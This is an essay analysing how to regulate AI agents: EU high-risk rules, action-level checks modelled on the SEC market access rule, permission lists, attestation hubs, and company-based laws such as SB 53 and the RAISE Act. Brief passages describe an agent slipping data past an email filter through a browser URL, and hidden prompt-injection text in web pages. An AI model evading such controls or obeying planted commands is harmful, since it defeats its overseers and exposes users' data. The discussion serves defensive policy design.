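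The hospital has its own duties as the deployer. It must follow the provider's instructions, tell applicants that it uses the system, and have trained staff with real authority oversee it. It must also keep the logs for at least six months and stop using the system if it finds a serious risk. Some deployers, including public bodies like this hospital, must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start. Uuk reports that they will have to send the results to a regulator, and that the Commission is taking comments on a template until January 15, 2027.

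These duties apply much closer to where harm could occur than anything in SB 53. The people carrying them out know which posts are vacant, who applied and what happens to rejected applicants. But the duties depend on staff being willing to disagree with the software. A recruiter who has one afternoon to review 400 applications may approve the software's ranking without reading much of it.

None of these high-risk rules applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer by amending the Act. The European Parliament gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on June 29. The duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems will start on the same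 two dates, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, and a company needs to know what that means for a system that ranks nurses. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The European Parliament reports that the rest are still in development. Deciding what is safe for each use separately takes a lot of work, and the EU has done it more slowly than it has regulated models, for which the Commission could rely on a code of practice.

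### General-purpose assistants and teams of agents

The Act's categories are easiest to apply to software built for one task. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that developers build a predictive model for a particular task and express that task in its training data. A credit-scoring model, for example, has an intended purpose almost by definition, unlike a chatbot that can write a poem, draft a contract and rank job applicants. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before such chatbots were in wide use.

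The European Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, try to deal with this. If a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, those uses will count as part of the intended purpose. The whole office assistant could therefore be high-risk because the firm's website promises help with "any office task".

The firm might exclude recruitment in its terms of service, but that would do little to keep the assistant out of the high-risk class if the firm's demonstration video showed it shortlisting candidates. To avoid that classification, the firm has to describe the assistant's limits clearly and consistently in everything it publishes. If the retailer then repurposes the assistant to rank applicants anyway, the retailer may take on the provider's duties. A shop with a dozen employees is unlikely to know about these duties,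 let alone be able to meet them.

Adding a person to the process does not lower a system's risk classification either. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and that human oversight is itself required for high-risk systems. Human involvement can still help show that the software's own task is only procedural or preparatory. The Commission's approach seems right, because otherwise a provider could avoid the rules by adding an "approve" button.

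The Commission also anticipates that companies will divide a sensitive task among several agents. One agent might extract facts from CVs, a second compare them with the vacancy, and a third write the shortlist. The first would probably qualify for an exemption on its own, but under the draft the three count as a single system if their combined purpose or output materially influences a decision about a person. A component can be exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not shape that decision.

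This should work when one company has designed the whole arrangement. The outcome is less clear when the retailer's assistant finds another firm's agent online and gives it part of the job. The draft depends on the linked agents serving an intended high-risk purpose, and nobody may have intended this combination.

The guidelines could still change. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page describes the text as a draft, open for comment until July 23, 2026, before formal adoption. No final version appears to have followed, and even a final version would not bind the courts.

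Other legislatures have built laws around lists of uses. Colorado's 2024 AI act, in its original form, covered systems that played a substantial part in "consequential decisions" in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. The state postponed the act's start in 2025. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI that includes uses in energy, medicine, hiring and lending. It also sets separate safety duties for systems trained with very large amounts of computing power, so South Korea, like the EU, has not relied on use alone.

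### Lists that reach too far or not far enough

Critics complain that use-based laws cover far too many ordinary businesses. Texas's HB 1709 would have required impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, among other things. If a restaurant chain paid a social network to advertise for cooks, the network's software would choose which users saw the advert, and people who never saw it would be less likely to apply. On a literal reading of the bill, the software would have affected their access to a job, and the chain might have had to write an assessment before advertising. The bill's sponsor replaced it with a much narrower one in March 2025.

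The EU deliberately covers this case by including targeted job adverts in its list of high-risk uses. The European Commission would treat a system as high-risk if it places these adverts on social media according to users' age or education. It makes exceptions for adverts placed only according to the content of a web page, and for general publicity about an employer that mentions no vacancy.

The Commission's concern is reasonable, because software that shows engineering jobs mostly to young men can exclude other people without their ever knowing. The dispute is over whether preventing this is worth the paperwork. The EU's exceptions make the burden more reasonable than a phrase like "consequential decision" would on its own, but they run to many pages, and a small employer would need a lawyer to read them.

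Regulating uses can be more burdensome than regulating models. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* quotes another writer's view that rules based on use or risk may sound friendlier to markets but often cover much more. SB 53 applies to a handful of developers, while HB 1709 could have reached thousands of companies that had never trained a model. People who favour use-based rules because they want less regulation should probably worry about this more than they do.

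A list of regulated uses can also be too short. Jeremie Harris, an AI safety advocate, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody could count all the uses of a tool like ChatGPT, according to openparliament.ca. People might use it in medicine one day and space exploration the next, so a regulator that handled each use separately would always be behind. Harris limited this point to the more extreme risks, which he thought came from the model itself. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, similarly objected that leaving airline AI to airline regulators and medical AI to medical regulators would make nobody responsible for a system that escaped human control.

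Supporters can reply that a law only has to list the uses where mistakes matter most, and that general laws against fraud or negligence cover many of the others. The Commission must also review the EU's list every year and can, without new legislation, add uses that meet certain conditions. Adding uses later is a reasonable way to handle a new kind of credit scoring, which regulators can observe for a while before they act, but it does not help much if a new use causes a catastrophe the first time somebody tries it.

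The list also depends on a system's intended purpose, but a system can have serious effects without being intended to. EU law covers AI intended to influence elections. *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026), an analysis by the European democracy group EPD, notes that the Commission's draft leaves out general recommendation systems that show political posts alongside other content. The Commission acknowledges that these systems can influence political opinions. A campaign's small advertising tool could therefore be high-risk while a feed that millions of voters read daily is not.

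Because of problems like these, Ball and Ramakrishnan's Carnegie Endowment paper argues that lawmakers should rely less on use-based rules for frontier AI, where the risks are still very uncertain. It does not conclude that such rules are worthless. This position is easier to defend than a general rejection, because the hospital that ranks nurses would need rules even if every frontier developer behaved perfectly.

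Agents create a further difficulty because their tools can change after the agents have been classified. The retailer's assistant, for example, might pass every check in January and gain access to the company bank account in March. A commentary in Fortune (2026) questions how a regulator could certify the way a system will use a tool that does not yet exist. It recommends evaluating AI continuously in real use, as societies supervise doctors and drivers.

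## The case for the single action

Societies also control doctors one act at a time. To prescribe a controlled drug, such as a strong painkiller, an American doctor needs a valid registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration, a verified patient record and a check for dangerous interactions with other medicines. Nobody has to inspect the doctor's reasoning. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes treating AI agents the same way. The agent may plan however it likes, but it cannot carry out a high-risk action until independent sources have confirmed the facts that make the action acceptable.

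### Why the check belongs at the act

An agent that drafts a command to delete a customer database but never runs it has harmed nobody. The harm begins when the command runs. A check just before then can use details that no earlier test could have included, such as which database the agent has chosen and how many records it holds.

A rule about an action also still applies when the model changes. If the retailer's assistant needs the owner's approval for any refund above €200, the rule works the same way whether the model took 10^24 or 10^26 operations to train. More efficient training weakens compute thresholds but doesn't weaken this rule. The rule also applies however the software firm describes the assistant's purpose on its website.

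In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) gives a technical reason for checking requests rather than the software that makes them. Rice's theorem, a mathematical result from 1953, shows that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour will have a given property, such as never leaking data. Agents often write and run their own programs, so nobody can build a tool that reliably certifies all of them in advance. It is easier to decide whether to allow a single request, such as one to send a certain file to a certain address. McCann, who works for the company Mashin, therefore proposes removing the agent's ability to affect anything directly and sending every request through one checkpoint.

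McCann's example is an agent with an email tool, a database tool and a web browser. A filter checks outgoing emails for sensitive data, but the agent can put the data into a web address and open it in the browser, which the filter doesn't cover. If every action went through a single checkpoint, the browser request would also be checked. Somebody would still need to have written a rule that recognises customer data inside a web address, and McCann concedes that a checkpoint with a bad policy will enforce it.

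The professions fit the argument less neatly than Salfeld-Nebgen suggests. A doctor's registration is evidence about the doctor rather than the prescription, and it comes after years of training and exams. Judges usually have to give reasons, and a higher court can overturn a ruling because the reasoning was poor. A doctor who passes every check but prescribes for bribes can go to prison, which presumably keeps some doctors honest. Institutions check both important acts and the people who perform them, so the precedent supports adding action checks to model tests more than it supports dropping the tests.

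Action checks also do little when a model's answer is itself dangerous. If a chatbot teaches somebody to grow a pathogen, a human carries out the later steps, which the checks don't cover. A criminal who downloads a model's weights can run an agent without the checks. People who want to regulate the trained model worry most about these cases.

### Existing duties on single acts

No general AI law requires authorisation for each action an agent takes, though California's SB 947 comes close for dismissals. Financial regulators have more experience with the idea. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers with direct access to an exchange. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) explains that automated trading had allowed ever larger volumes of trades across the country's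 many trading systems.

The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires brokers to have controls that reject certain orders before they reach the market. One control must stop orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. Another must stop likely mistakes, meaning orders that have an unreasonable price or size or seem to be duplicates. If a trader means to buy 1,000 shares but types 1,000,000, a broker's limit of 50,000 shares per order would stop the order before it reached the exchange.

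The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the controls apply equally to orders that a trader enters by hand and orders that a computer generates. A floor broker who takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it in person may also check it by hand. Once any electronic system helps to execute the trade, the check must be automatic too. That seems a sensible principle for agents, since a person can't keep up with software that acts hundreds of times a minute.

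The broker must keep the financial limits under its direct and exclusive control. It can buy the checking software from an independent supplier, but it can't let customers adjust their own credit limits during the day. An agent allowed to edit its own permissions would be in much the same position as a customer who could do that.

The trading firm Knight Capital broke the rule in August 2012. While processing 212 small customer orders, its system sent millions of orders into the market within 45 minutes and made more than 4 million trades, according to the SEC's order. Knight lost over $460 million. The system was making about 1,500 trades a second, far too many for a person to approve. Because the average trade was only about 100 shares, a limit on the size of each order would probably have let most of the orders through. A limit on Knight's total exposure or a test for duplicate orders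 would have had a better chance of stopping the losses.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). Compliance Week reports that the charges included claims that Knight lacked adequate controls immediately before orders went out and that its financial controls could not keep the firm within its overall capital limit. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails identifying a related error, but nobody acted on them promptly.

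Knight's offence was its failure to maintain working controls, rather than any one of the 4 million trades. A similar law for agents would require checks on actions, but it would still hold a company responsible for the quality of those checks. Brokers still find it difficult to maintain good controls. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lists common failings on its *Market Access Rule* page, including limits set at unreasonable levels and separate control systems that nobody considers together.

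European payment law ties a check even more closely to a single act. Since September 2019, under the second Payment Services Directive, payment companies have had to use strong customer authentication for most online payments. Customers must prove who they are with at least two of the following: something they know, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. The approval is specific to an amount and a payee, so it no longer works if a thief changes the payee afterwards. Payment companies can skip the check in some cases, including many payments of up to €30 and payments to people the customer has marked as trusted. An agent with access to an account could presumably make some of these payments without the account's owner noticing.

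Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Companies may make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

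Article 22 gives weaker protection than a check on a share order, because it may begin only after the bank has refused the loan. Since it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, companies also have an incentive to add an employee who approves everything, although European regulators have said that token involvement doesn't exempt a decision. Article 22 shares the main attraction of the American rule, which is that nobody has to classify the software first. A refusal can trigger it whether the bank used a large language model or a simple scoring formula.

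### Permission lists and least privilege

The simplest way to control an agent's actions is to sort them into a list of "allow", "ask" and "deny". The retailer could allow its assistant to read invoices, make it ask before sending an email, and deny it any means of deleting customer records. The software around the model enforces the list, so a blocked deletion stays blocked even if the model misunderstands its instructions.

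Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, uses a version of this. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes CodeBuddy's default settings. The agent can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. It also needs approval to fetch something from the internet or run a command on the computer, though the user can approve a command permanently.

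This last default is odd, because commands can do much more damage than file edits. Tencent partly compensates by checking for suspicious additions. If a developer has approved a command that downloads a web page and the agent later adds an instruction to write an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can require approval again. It also explains complicated commands in plain language to help developers who aren't sure what they are approving.

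Permission lists usually follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. An agent that finds unpaid invoices needs to read the accounts but not change them. IMDA adds that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. A shop assistant who can't open the payroll file shouldn't be able to have an agent open it.

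Singapore's guidance recommends fixed technical limits over written instructions. An agent that has been told not to use the payment tool can still use it, unless its access is removed. Removing access is harder when an agent operates a computer by clicking and typing as a person would. Such an agent doesn't need a separate tool for each action, so the retailer can't simply remove the payment tool. It would have to restrict the accounts and websites that the agent can reach, or recognise a payment from what is on the screen.

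Singapore launched a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from MDDI, the country's digital ministry. A revised version came out in May and was updated in June. The framework is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Banks and other financial companies may face stricter expectations. In July, CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026) reported that Singapore's financial regulator had proposed safeguards that could mean more safety checks before an agent carries out a task.

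Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published similar advice for ordinary users on October 27, 2026. *Cuidado con lo que le confías* (roughly, "be careful what you entrust to it") tells people not to grant unlimited access. Reading is different from sending, changing or deleting, so an agent that needs to read one calendar should get permission only for that. The AEPD warns against permanent "always allow" permissions unless the user really needs them and understands their scope. By that standard, CodeBuddy's permanent approvals deserve some suspicion.

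The Spanish authority also explains why an agent's instructions are a poor substitute for permissions. A web page or email can contain hidden commands, such as white text on a white background, that lead an agent to do something its user never requested. No measure removes this risk completely, so the authority recommends limiting what a deceived agent could do and avoiding tasks that combine material from strangers, access to private data and the power to act. "Summarise my new emails and reply to all of them" combines all three. Anyone who needs such a task should have the agent ask before it sends, shares, pays for or publishes anything.

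*AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) notes that the guide also says users should learn how to stop an agent and revoke its access before they need to. Providers, it says, should offer an immediate stop and a history of what the agent has done. A small retailer depends heavily on the provider here, because it can't use a stop function that the provider hasn't built.

### Actions that are hard to undo

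A sensible permission list is stricter about actions that can't be undone. An agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can move it, but it can't take back an email that a customer has already read. IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications. It also recommends approval for other high-stakes actions and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent accessing a database outside its normal work.

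Applied literally, this rule would require the retailer to approve all eleven invoice reminders. That could take a minute if the assistant showed the names and amounts on one screen. But the rule would be hard to manage for a company that sends 10,000 routine messages a day, so organisations need to consider how much harm a mistake would do as well as whether they can undo it.

Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, did this before letting an agent handle its internal IT requests. It asked how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted the requests into tiers, as IMDA describes:

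| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, requests for access | Act when the user confirms, without an engineer |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between programs | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 3 | 10% | Software releases, security changes | Nothing |

A reviewer looks at a sample of the first tier every two weeks. Dayos reports that the new system cut its annual licensing costs by $121,000, but the case study gives no error rates, so it is better evidence that the method is practical than that it is safe.

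A person who approves an agent's actions may stop reading them, like the recruiter with 400 applications. To detect this, the Singapore framework suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take. Approval requests should be short but mention the risk. The Spanish guide tells users to check the recipient, amount, date and attachment themselves, because a summary can leave out the important part.

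The system also needs a rule for when nobody answers an approval request. IMDA recommends refusing the action if the approver is unreachable or if the agent tries something that no approval policy covers. This default matters most for new tools. If the retailer connects its bank account in March, the assistant should be unable to make payments until someone decides which ones to allow.

A person can also approve limits in advance instead of every step. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, does this with an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director signs a digital authorisation that sets which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and how much it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against these limits and blocks any that exceed them. The agent never receives salary figures or bank details,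 so a malicious message can't trick it into revealing them.

The cap on the transfer would stop a payroll ten times too large, but on its own it wouldn't catch a mistake that swapped two employees' salaries, because the total would be the same.

### Evidence from outside the agent

Permission lists and spending caps work well for checking the contents of a request, such as which tool the agent would use or how much it would spend. They are less useful when safety depends on a fact outside the request. For example, a request to release new software can have the right form even though the software failed its tests that morning.

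Salfeld-Nebgen's model is designed for these cases. The agent cannot directly carry out a high-risk action. It has to apply to a separate program, which Salfeld-Nebgen calls a hub, and provide evidence from sources the hub already trusts. Each source "attests" to a fact by providing a signed statement that the fact is true.

Suppose an agent has finished a new feature for a shopping website and is ready to release it to customers. It first declares that intention to the hub. The hub replies with a random identification code for this one release and a list of the evidence required. The agent then contacts three services: one that runs the automated tests, one that records code reviews, and one that scans for security weaknesses.

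The testing service might report that all tests passed and that they ran 94.2% of the code. It adds the release's code and an expiry time, then signs the whole statement with a secret key. The agent delivers the statement to the hub but can't alter it without invalidating the signature. It also can't sign a statement of its own, because it doesn't have the key.

The hub checks that every signature is genuine, that each statement carries the right code and is still in date, and that nothing is missing. A test result from last week's release would fail because it has a different code. Only then does the hub apply its rule, which allows the release if all of these are true:

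- the tests passed
- coverage is at least 80%
- at least two reviewers approved the change
- no review comments remain unresolved
- the scan found no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities

The rule is fixed, so the same evidence always produces the same decision. The release goes ahead with 94.2% coverage, two approvals and a clean scan, but not with 79% coverage, however good a case the agent could make for an exception. If the rule allows the release, the hub either releases the software itself or gives the agent a narrow, signed permission to do so.

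The hub then records the decision and the evidence in a log that links each entry mathematically to the ones before it. If somebody changes an entry, the ones after it no longer match. An outside auditor can therefore check the signatures and reapply the rule without relying on the company's account.

One approved action can also serve as evidence for another. In Salfeld-Nebgen's medical example, an agent that wants to prescribe a drug to a transferred patient must first show that an earlier request to release the patient's medical records was approved and carried out. The agent looks up the requirements each time it acts, so a hospital could add a new one without retraining the model or rewriting the agent. This is an advantage over safeguards built into the model, which the hospital usually can't change.

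The model is a proof of concept, and Salfeld-Nebgen presents worked examples rather than results from a hospital or software company. But the paper draws on well-established methods for signing software components and keeping tamper-evident records, so the uncertainty is mostly about whether organisations can supply good evidence and good rules.

### What the evidence cannot settle

The hub controls only the actions on its list, and Salfeld-Nebgen leaves each organisation to decide which actions need evidence. That decision can be difficult. Dayos put password resets in its lowest tier because staff can reverse them, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, changing it back won't recover the files the impostor copied. The organisation also has to choose the right rule, since a coverage requirement of 80% might be fine for a shopping website but reckless for a pacemaker.

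A genuine signature doesn't make a statement true. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that a compromised source or a stolen key would defeat the checks that depend on it. An accurate report can also be weak evidence. If the agent that wrote the feature also wrote the tests, the testing service can correctly report that they all passed, even though they never tested the part that fails. The rule as written also doesn't require the two reviewers to be people, so a company could satisfy it with two copies of the same model, without getting an independent opinion.

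Facts can change between the check and the action. In the paper's example, the testing service's statement expires at 12:05. If researchers announce a serious vulnerability at 12:03, the agent could still release the software at 12:04, relying on a scan that was correct when the service signed it. Shorter expiry times and a second check by the hub immediately before the action reduce this risk, but some gap always remains.

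Checks also take time and engineering work. A ten-second wait for three services to respond hardly matters for a release that happens twice a day. It would be absurd for every address that an office assistant looks up, and Knight Capital's trading system ran too fast to allow it. Salfeld-Nebgen recommends the full procedure only for high-stakes actions, with lighter controls such as permission lists and rate limits for everything else.

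Even perfect evidence shows little about why an agent wants to act. The agent might request a properly documented action for a bad reason, or reach a harmful goal through steps that each pass their own check. Salfeld-Nebgen compares this to a doctor who follows every procedure while prescribing for an illegitimate purpose, and suggests human review of unusual patterns. Checking each action also doesn't control the order in which an agent works unless the rules specify it. A laboratory that needs its agent to follow a fixed safety protocol would have to control the whole workflow, because correct paperwork at the end would not make up for a dangerous step in the middle.

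## The case for regulating the company instead

When Knight Capital's trading controls failed, the SEC fined the firm. Every safety duty similarly falls on a person or organisation, because software can't pay a fine or hire better engineers. Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and also base the law's coverage on the company, so that a developer would be covered because of how much it spends on advanced AI, even if none of its models had crossed a compute threshold.

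### Spending as the trigger

Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Research counts if its stated or foreseeable aim is a model that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, or better. If a company spent $700 million last year and has budgeted $1.3 billion for this one, the law would cover it immediately, before it trained anything with the extra money.

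The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. A legislature could choose another, or count only spending on computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought five to ten American firms were building frontier systems in 2025.

With a spending trigger, no one has to decide when a changed model counts as new. Developers constantly retrain, adjust and combine their models. Requiring a report after every small change would create constant paperwork, but if only big changes count, a developer may add a dangerous ability in small steps without reporting it. SB 53 requires a report on each new model and each "substantially modified" one, and leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide what is substantial.

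Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in anything it is training, storing or deploying. It would also have to disclose major decisions between reports, whether or not the result counts as a new model.

The trigger also doesn't depend on test results, so a company that has spent $1 billion is covered whatever it finds. If a law applied only to models with proven dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to test for those properties.

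A company could get around the rule by splitting its research between several subsidiaries that each spend $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that with so few firms at the frontier the split would be easy to spot. I find that convincing for subsidiaries, but less so for a company's internal accounts. The company might record part of its engineers' work as research on some narrow product, and a regulator would need to understand the research to object.

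### Dangers outside any single model

The main argument for company-wide duties is that some dangers don't come from the properties of any one model. Suppose a developer discovers a training method that achieves the same results with a tenth of the computing power, and a foreign government steals it and can now build powerful models of its own. Testing the developer's models would not have revealed the developer's poor security.

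People inside the company can do similar damage. A developer that doesn't vet new staff may hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Its managers may also quietly abolish a committee meant to catch such sabotage.

Teams of small models are another problem for model-based rules. Developers increasingly split a large task among agents that work in parallel. If each agent runs on a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations, the model falls below both the European and American thresholds, and running a hundred copies doesn't increase its training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no good reason to assume such a team is less dangerous than one large model.

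The paper's last example is a developer that uses its own models internally, perhaps to make money on the financial markets. The paper accepts that a use-based law could cover some of this internal use. But the danger may also come from a combination of models that only the developer has. It might have a highly capable agent that knows nothing about making pathogens, and a much weaker model that was trained on dangerous biological data. Each might pass its own assessment, but nobody would have assessed the two together.

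Most of these examples show that a law's duties should extend beyond the model, but not that its trigger has to. A law could use a compute threshold to identify the developer and then require it to vet its staff, and the EU already requires developers of systemic-risk models to protect their physical infrastructure. The team of small models is an exception, because a developer that trained only small models would never meet a model-based trigger. Otherwise, the case for a spending trigger depends mostly on how outdated compute thresholds become.

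### Banks and drugs

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates many financial companies based on features such as their size, because their products change quickly and depend on how the company behaves. A savings account can become risky overnight if the bank's internal controls fail. By contrast, regulators approve each drug separately, and once a pill has left the factory, the manufacturer's conduct usually can't make it more dangerous.

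A model that customers reach over the internet is more like the savings account, because the developer can change it overnight, relax its safeguards or stop monitoring for misuse. But a model whose weights the developer has published is more like the pill, because the copies stay the same even if the company reforms itself or goes bankrupt. The comparison is therefore a stronger argument for regulating companies that keep their weights private.

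Regulators use more than one method in both the drug and financial industries. They inspect drug factories as well as approve drugs, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that consumer protection laws cover particular financial products.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

American states have moved partway towards this proposal. California's SB 53, which combines a model test with a company test, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Developers whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, is below the law's threshold must still report on each new frontier model and on serious incidents, but they don't have to write and follow a safety framework.

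New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the signed text identified developers by their spending on computing, and that the amendments would use the $500 million revenue test instead. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final text, from the New York State Senate, closely follows California's law but is stricter in several places.

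| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Model test | More than 10^26 training operations | The same |
| Company test for heavier duties | More than $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
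| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York will also require each large developer to pay a share of the new office's costs and to file a statement every two years naming its main owners. A large developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This is fairly close to how governments register banks, and the department in charge already supervises New York's banks and insurers.

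Both laws concern only catastrophic risk, which excludes harms such as an assistant deleting a retailer's customer database. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a frontier model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evading human control.

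SB 53 covers some of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples better than others. Its rules on in-house use address the developer that runs its own models. If a large developer makes a material change to its framework, such as removing a safety committee, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. These whistleblower rules may be the most useful protection against a company that ignores its own procedures, because an outsider reading the published framework would see nothing wrong.

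The law is weaker on stolen training methods and on groups of agents running on small models. AGORA's copy of the text requires the framework to explain how the developer protects unreleased weights, but doesn't mention training methods. The framework also applies to "frontier models", so a hundred agents running on a small model fall outside it. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it.

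Legislators also removed some company duties before the bill passed. According to the California State Assembly, they dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, among other changes.

### The White House accord

The federal government has taken up the company approach without making it law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

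*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

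Banks use a similar arrangement so that the people who run a control are not the only ones who judge it. The first layer is about models, but the other three are about how the company supervises itself, and a rule that only set standards for models would leave those three out.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

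- by December 31, 2026, form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls
- by January 31, 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one on December 31, receive the first audit in 2028 and still have met its commitment. The commitment to hold a board meeting is weaker still, since the companies only "will aim to" hold it, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

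The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. A promise to hire an outside auditor still goes further than SB 53, which requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but not to hire any. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

### Whether federal law overrides the states

The Trump administration has also tried to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 11, 2025 told federal agencies to challenge those that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Such an order can lead to lawsuits, but it can't repeal a state statute. Congress can override state laws (pre-emption), and SB 53 provides that it won't apply if Congress does so.

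Members of both houses have drafted bills that would regulate the company. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would bar states from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

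A Senate draft reported in September would have gone further, giving AI firms a duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models, while also overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026, so SB 53 still applies. Both drafts would place duties on AI companies, so if Congress does override the states, large developers will probably remain the main target of regulation, but under federal rather than state supervision.

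### Firms that company rules would miss

Gardhouse and colleagues object that laws limited to large developers may miss highly capable agents that smaller organisations build or deploy. California's legislature anticipated this in SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

How many firms escape depends on how the law measures size. A start-up with $3 billion from investors and no sales could train an enormous model without meeting SB 53's revenue test. It would have to publish a basic report, but not a safety framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it in full once it spent more than $1 billion in a year, so their test seems better for new companies. Neither test would help with a firm that built something dangerous for $80 million.

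Both state laws also leave out organisations that only use AI, however large, such as a big bank that lets agents move money between customers' accounts. Financial regulators already supervise the bank as a company and could ask about its agents, but an online shop of the same size has no comparable supervisor.

Foreign developers are harder to regulate. Some of the strongest models with published weights come from Chinese companies, and anyone can download them. The RAISE Act applies to frontier models that operate even partly in New York, so in principle it could cover a Chinese developer whose model a New York firm runs on its own computers. But if the developer has no staff or money in the United States, the state would struggle to collect a penalty. The New York firm would probably have no obligations under the act, because it did not train the model.

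Ball and Ramakrishnan leave aside narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims, and accept that some harmful uses may need new laws in addition to company rules. They think frontier companies will still need special supervision if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller firms, because the newest systems will have risks that older ones don't. A second set of company rules might work for the smaller firms, if there were few enough of those firms.

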